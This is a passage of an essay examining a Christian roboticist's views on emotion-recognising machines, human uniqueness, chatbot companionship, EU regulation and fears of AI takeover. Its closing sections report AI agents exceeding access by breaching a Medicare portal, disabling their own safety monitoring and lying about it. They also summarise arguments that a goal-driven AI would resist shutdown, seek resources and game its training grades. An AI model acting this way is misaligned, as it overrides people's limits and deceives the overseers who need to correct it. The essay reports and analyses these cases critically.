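That premise makes the contrast more plausible. C. S. Lewis explained the creed in *Mere Christianity* (1952) by pointing out that a man begets a child, who is human, but makes a statue, which is not. The contrast also has a biblical basis in Genesis 5:3, where Adam has a son "in his own likeness, in his own image". In Genesis, God gives the image by creating people, and parents apparently pass it on by having children, but nobody passes it on by building something.

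The moral theologian Oliver O'Donovan developed the distinction in *Begotten or Made?* (1984), a book about reproductive medicine. He argued that the children we beget are like us and equal to us, whereas the things we make are at our disposal, because we determine what they are. He worried that parents and doctors would come to think of children as products. Reproductive medicine also shows why the method of production cannot settle whether someone is begotten or made. A child conceived in a laboratory dish with doctors' help is as human as any other, because the child has human parents and a human nature.

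A robot has neither, which is a good reason to say that robots are not human. It is harder to say whether something could be a person without being human. Christian tradition teaches that angels are persons, although nobody gave birth to them. NALS's *Re-membering the personhood of god in the age of Artificial intelligence* argues from the birth of Jesus that a "birthed body" is fundamental to who we are. That may be true of human persons, but angels and Adam are awkward cases for anyone who wants to make birth a requirement for all persons.

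### Can people have meaningful relationships with machines?

Robinson calls it a "trap" to think that humans can have meaningful relationships with machines. "Meaningful" here could mean that the relationship matters to the human, or that each side matters to the other.

Some relationships with machines matter to the human. In *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships*, Wyatt (2020) retells a story from the sociologist Sherry Turkle about Miriam, an elderly woman in a care facility, and Paro, a robot that behaves like a baby seal. Miriam was depressed after a difficult encounter with her son and thought the robot was depressed too. She stroked it and told it she knew things were hard, and it turned its head towards her and purred. Turkle accepts that this comforted Miriam, but adds that "she was in fact alone".

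The notice for the 2018 lecture, on the Faraday Institute site, frames the issue using the distinction between I-you and I-it relations, which the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber made famous in *I and Thou* (1923). The notice associates I-you relations with self-giving love between persons, but Buber thought that someone could meet even a tree as a "you". On his view, Miriam's attitude to the seal might count as an I-you relation. If such a relation requires love in both directions, her attitude counts only if there is somebody in the seal to love her back.

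Wyatt argues that a machine could not show real compassion, because compassion must be freely given and draws on shared experience, and a machine cannot know what it is to suffer or to fear death. As a paediatrician, he cared for families facing terrible losses. He sees the essence of caring as one human being telling another that he too understands fear and loss and will not abandon them, which would be false coming from a chatbot.

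Wyatt also argues that machines cannot enter into genuine human relationships because they do not share our flesh. This is less convincing as a general rule, since Christians believe that people had relationships with God long before "the Word became flesh". Wyatt could reply that he means relationships between humans, and that God took on a human body to share human life. His argument would then rule out a machine as a *human* friend, but not a lesser kind of relationship with one.

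The writer Nigel Cameron suggested to Wyatt that some machines might have "analogous personhood". An analogous friend could help someone learn to make real friends, or fill in while a real friend was away. Wyatt sees the benefits but worries about what people would learn. Children who grow up giving orders to a digital assistant are practising a relationship with something human-like that exists only to obey, which he compares to having a slave. Companies also have a commercial reason to make people attached to their products. Wyatt discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Toby Walsh for a law to prevent people from mistaking machines for humans, for instance by having chatbots remind users that they are talking to a machine. Rosalind Picard, in her interview for The Gospel Coalition, allows that emotionally intelligent technology can sometimes help people to flourish, but she too thinks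 that companion chatbots should alarm Christians.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. In all the groups, people who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

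That last result fits Wyatt's fears, but it is weaker evidence than the random assignment might suggest. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than going without. Loneliness scores also do not measure whether a relationship is real, since people can be lonely in a marriage.

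In a passage of Genesis that Robinson does not quote, God says that it is not good for the man to be alone and then brings him the animals. The man names them, but none is a suitable partner. Animals are worth having as company, but the story suggests that they are not enough. Robinson could take the same view of chatbots, although a chatbot, unlike a dog, cannot be fond of a person. That view would be easier to defend than his flat denial that relationships with machines can be meaningful.

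### Two other defences of human uniqueness

Other Christian defences of human uniqueness depend less than Robinson's on what machines cannot do. In *Robots, AI and human uniqueness*, a chapter in the 2021 book *The Robot Will See You Now*, the theologian Robert Song agrees that there are "formidable engineering problems" in the way of human-like AI, but he refuses to rest his case on them. He points out that the Word became human flesh, which gives Christians a reason to think that humans have an exclusive place in creation. A clever robot is much more unsettling to someone who already thinks that humans are machines, and Williams, in his article for Faith & Thought, cites Song's chapter for the view that the main threat to Christian belief comes from the materialist assumptions behind AI.

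Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer at Oxford, gave a Faraday Institute lecture in November 2025 titled *Is Artificial General Intelligence compatible with a Christian worldview?* He says in the abstract that many leading developers think the drive for artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence, only makes sense for atheists (Tarassenko, 2025). He disagrees, defending the uniqueness of human beings and arguing that a Christian viewpoint is "entirely consistent" with a commitment to developing such systems.

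God's becoming human, on which Song's argument rests, would not show that a machine could never be a person of some other kind. But the argument does not have to change as technology improves. If engineers built a machine that cared about people, Robinson would have to give up his second step, while Song could still say that God had become a human being and not a machine.

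## His hopes and fears for AI

Robinson expects machines that read emotions to do a lot of good. In his 2019 chapter he mentions uses in teaching, driving, medicine and video calls, and he worked on several of these himself. He also thinks machines can do serious harm, but only because people build them badly or with bad intentions, and he does not expect them to take over.

### Uses for emotion-reading machines

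The application with the best evidence is a set of online games for autistic children, from a European project called ASC-Inclusion. *The ASC-Inclusion Perceptual Serious Gaming Platform for Autistic Children*, which Robinson co-wrote with Marchi, Schuller and others, starts from the difficulty autistic people often have in interpreting verbal and non-verbal cues. In one exercise, a child copies an expression or gesture in front of a webcam, and the software suggests how to make the copy more accurate.

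Shimrit Fridenson-Hayo, another co-author, tested the game with colleagues in a randomised trial in Israel and Sweden. According to *Therapeutic and Preventive Use of Video Games in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, a systematic review, 43 of the 83 children, all aged six to nine, played at home for at least two hours a week over eight weeks, while the other 40 stayed on a waiting list and had their usual treatment. The players became significantly better at recognising emotions, and their parents reported better social behaviour. According to Autism-Europe's *ASC-Inclusion* page, 78.9% of parents in the game group noticed a positive change.

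The parents knew that their children were playing the game, so their reports are weaker evidence than the tests of emotion recognition. The comparison with a waiting list also cannot show how much the emotion-reading software contributed, since two hours a week with a good picture book might have helped too. Still, this is a sensible use of the technology. The software can correct a child's copy of a smile by comparing two faces, without having to infer what the child feels. Psychologists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett doubt that a machine can read feelings from a face.

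Robinson imagines a driver who is late for a meeting, in heavy traffic in an unfamiliar city, when his navigation system tells him to make a U-turn. An emotionally aware car would hold back phone calls, turn off the radio and even let him carry on in the wrong direction until he had calmed down. Such a car is difficult to test because researchers cannot repeat the same traffic jam on a real road, and simulators tend not to engage people. As a compromise, Robinson and Ian Davies had people sit in the laboratory and fly real helicopters by remote control, and found that the participants became strongly invested in the task. Robinson's University of Cambridge publication list also includes studies of drivers' glances, drowsy drivers' yawns and the timing of notifications in cars.

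The chapter gives no evidence that any of this has made driving safer. Most alerts about a confused driver would probably be false, since drivers are rarely confused. But Robinson has chosen a mild response, so a false alarm would usually do no more than delay a phone call. The same error rate would be much worse in a system that took over the steering.

His other hopes had been tested less. He thought online lessons could speed up or slow down when software detected boredom or confusion. He and Shazia Afzal published several papers on measuring students' emotions, but measuring them is only the first step towards teaching better. He also thought that robots strong enough to help a health professional care for elderly people at home might arrive soon. Such a robot would have to detect the unspoken mental states of both patient and carer, and "reassure them through its own expression". This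 is in tension with his warning against relationships with machines, because a robot's kind face reassures a frightened patient mainly if the patient believes, at least for a moment, that the kindness is real.

According to Robinson, companies were already using the technology on a large scale by 2019 to measure how audiences responded to videos and brands. The people whose faces the software analyzes may benefit little from this.

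### Privacy and the European ban

In the abstract of his 2013 lecture, Robinson wrote that there were "important issues of privacy and personal expression" to consider. The 2019 chapter describes cameras that watch students, drivers and television audiences, but it does not mention privacy.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it would not apply to software that guesses a worker's mood from typed messages. Under the Act's preamble, pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. In other settings, the Act permits emotion recognition but generally requires whoever uses it to tell the people concerned.

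Of Robinson's applications, adaptive teaching faces the greatest legal risk. A school in the EU that used a camera to look for bored pupils would probably be breaking the law, even if it meant to help them. The autism game is safer, because children can play it at home and a clinic could rely on the medical exception. A haulage company could probably monitor its drivers for drowsiness, but not for resentment of their manager.

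The preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that emotional expression varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person, which makes the systems unreliable. Robinson largely agrees, since he denies that they are precision instruments. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee can hardly refuse the camera, and if she knows it is being used to score her mood, she has a reason to smile whatever she feels. Better software would not solve this problem for what Robinson called personal expression, because a more accurate system would make it harder for her to keep her feelings to herself.

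### Frightening robots and invisible ones

Robinson thinks the public worries about the wrong machines. He traces this fear through the golem of Jewish folklore, *Frankenstein*, Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the robot Maria in *Metropolis*, and *Westworld*. The artificial beings in these stories look like humans, become sentient without their makers' help and usually turn on them. Real robots, by contrast, weld cars, assist surgeons or vacuum the floor. In the abstract of *Synthetic emotions and the imago Dei*, he adds newspaper stories, including a report of a robot that repeatedly escaped from its laboratory.

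His own research complicates this account. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen, and measured how negative they were about robots. Nearly half answered at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where Riek was exhibiting a robot, and the rest online. People who had seen more of the films tended to have more positive attitudes. The correlation was modest, at 0.28, so film-watching accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, which all have likeable robots, made a significant difference individually, and *Terminator* made no detectable difference.

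Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction may already be more interested in technology, so the films may not have caused the attitudes. Researchers at Penn State similarly found that older adults who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. These results make it doubtful that the stories have simply frightened people. They do not refute Robinson, because somebody can like robots and still assume that a dangerous one would look like Arnold Schwarzenegger.

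Religion may also have shaped what people expect of AI. At the Faraday Institute's weekend course in 2016, Singler argued that groups who speculate about the future of AI, even secular ones, draw on religious ideas about the end of the world. This may explain why predictions of superintelligence often sound like prophecy. Religious influence does not show that the predictions are false, and anyone who wants to dismiss them has to look at the reasons people give for them.

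Robinson's more useful point is that the powerful machines are often invisible. He borrows a definition of a robot from Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Cerf counts any system that takes in information, processes it and produces outputs with perceptible effects. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, but it directs attention to what a system can do rather than whether it has a face. Robinson's examples are the telephone network, satellite navigation and automatic trading, which "exercise autonomy and wield considerable power over our lives". An AI agent that works through other people's computers also fits the definition, though he wrote before such agents were common.

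### Motivation and competence

Robinson considers it a "category error" to treat any of these systems as a person. The idea goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 imagined a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor has mistaken the university for one more building. Singler names Ryle as one source of the similar argument she heard at the 2016 course.

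At the same course, Robinson spoke about the ethics of these machines, as the title of the recording indicates (Robinson, 2016, *Ethical Implications of Emotionally Responsive Machines*). By 2019 he thought that they raised no new kind of ethical issue, but "the same ethical issues as those confronting any profession", which he calls motivation and competence. His example for motivation is autonomous weapons, which people may use for evil, and his example for competence is automatic trading.

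A trading failure at Knight Capital, an American firm, in August 2012 is a good example, though he does not describe one himself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. In 45 minutes, the system sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Nobody intended this, and it can be explained without supposing that the software had rebelled. A careful check of the eighth server would have prevented it.

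Robinson traces both kinds of failure to the fall, because flawed people make flawed machines. He returns to the subject in his 2021 introduction to *The Robot Will See You Now*. Jennifer George, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, notes in her review of the book that the introduction ends with the mandate God gave humans at creation. Readers who do not believe in the fall can still accept that people are often greedy and careless. But if these faults are permanent, as the doctrine implies, a course in professional ethics will not cure them, and society needs outside checks on the people who build AI. The 2019 chapter says only that the risks "must be understood and managed".

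In the 2021 introduction, Robinson compares AI with atomic weapons and climate change. Atomic weapons suit his argument well, since a bomb has no desires but is still extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. Climate change suits it less well, because little of the damage came from malice or bad engineering. Most of the people who burned coal and oil wanted heat and transport, and their engines worked as intended, but the effects of a vast number of ordinary choices added up. AI could do harm in a similar way if each company believed that slowing down alone would just hand the lead to a rival.

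He also cites G. H. Hardy, a Cambridge mathematician who was proud that his work was useless. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. The atomic bomb, whose energy relativity explains, came five years later, and armed forces now protect their messages with codes based on number theory. Hardy was a pacifist by temperament and one of the best mathematicians of his time, so he had both good motives and competence. In his chapter, Robinson locates the dangers in the "creators" of machines. Hardy's case suggests that they also lie in the people who later find uses for what the creators made.

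### Can a machine take over without feeling anything?

Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Robinson names him, along with Martin Rees, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, among those who talk of AI taking over. The 2019 chapter responds to such warnings that the dangers are real, but that they are the human risks of motivation and competence and "are not the dangers of sentient machines in humanoid form taking over the world".

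This does not answer Hawking, whose argument did not depend on AI being sentient. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2015, he wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A system that is extremely good at achieving its goals is dangerous if those goals conflict with ours, whether or not it feels anything.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a fuller version in *Human Compatible* (2019), published the same year as Robinson's chapter. Russell agrees that films about machines that wake up and hate people miss the point. He starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what we want. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to prevent that. Extra money, computing power and access would help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek those too.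 If it could plan better than the people trying to correct it, they might fail.

Robinson accepts the beginning of this argument. He writes that machine learning allows the guidance people build into their systems to become "increasingly imprecise, which can lead to unintended consequences". He also warns readers not to conclude that the machines have become sentient. This is good advice, but Russell's argument does not require that conclusion. Robinson could more usefully challenge the later steps. A real AI system may not pursue one goal as single-mindedly as the coffee robot, and people may notice the trouble in time to stop it. The chapter does not discuss either possibility.

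Some events of 2026 are relevant here. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

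None of these agents had to be sentient to do what it did. The monitoring cases are more worrying, because Russell's argument predicts that agents would weaken oversight. But the agents may simply have been too focused on finishing a job and treated the monitoring as an obstacle. That explanation is only mildly comforting, since the coffee robot has the same problem. Still, incidents like these, which people discovered and reported, are far from a machine that nobody can stop.

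Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The three-year estimate is a personal judgement and may be wrong. But his reasons don't depend on humanoid robots or on machines having feelings, so Robinson's case against sentient machines doesn't affect them.

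### When the makers cannot explain a failure

Robinson would presumably attribute the OpenAI incidents to a lack of competence, assuming that nobody at the company wanted them. He writes that when a system has unintended consequences, "it is simply a failure of the human designers to implement the systems correctly."

The word "simply" is hard to defend. At Knight Capital, investigators could identify the server that the firm had missed, and any competent engineer would have known how to avoid the mistake. When an OpenAI agent weakened its monitoring, the behaviour had emerged from training rather than from a faulty line of code, and the company could not fully explain it afterwards. If incompetence means doing worse than a skilled colleague would have done, it is not clear that OpenAI's engineers were incompetent, because no one else has a reliable way to prevent such behaviour either.

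Robinson could reply that competence includes knowing the limits of one's skill. A surgeon who attempts an operation that nobody knows how to perform safely cannot excuse a death by saying that other surgeons would have failed too. She needed a very good reason to operate, and the patient's consent. By this standard, a company that releases agents it does not understand may be at fault even if its engineers are the best in the world. Whether it is at fault depends partly on why it released them.

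This is a good reply, and it keeps the responsibility with people, where Robinson wants it. But it establishes who is to blame, not how bad the harm could be. If an AI system escaped human control, its makers would be responsible, but everyone else would still have to live with the result. Robinson's standard also implies stricter requirements for the industry than he sets out in his chapter. An engineer who could not explain why her last bridge fell down would not normally get permission to build a bigger one, and the same standard would apply to AI developers who could not explain their systems' failures.
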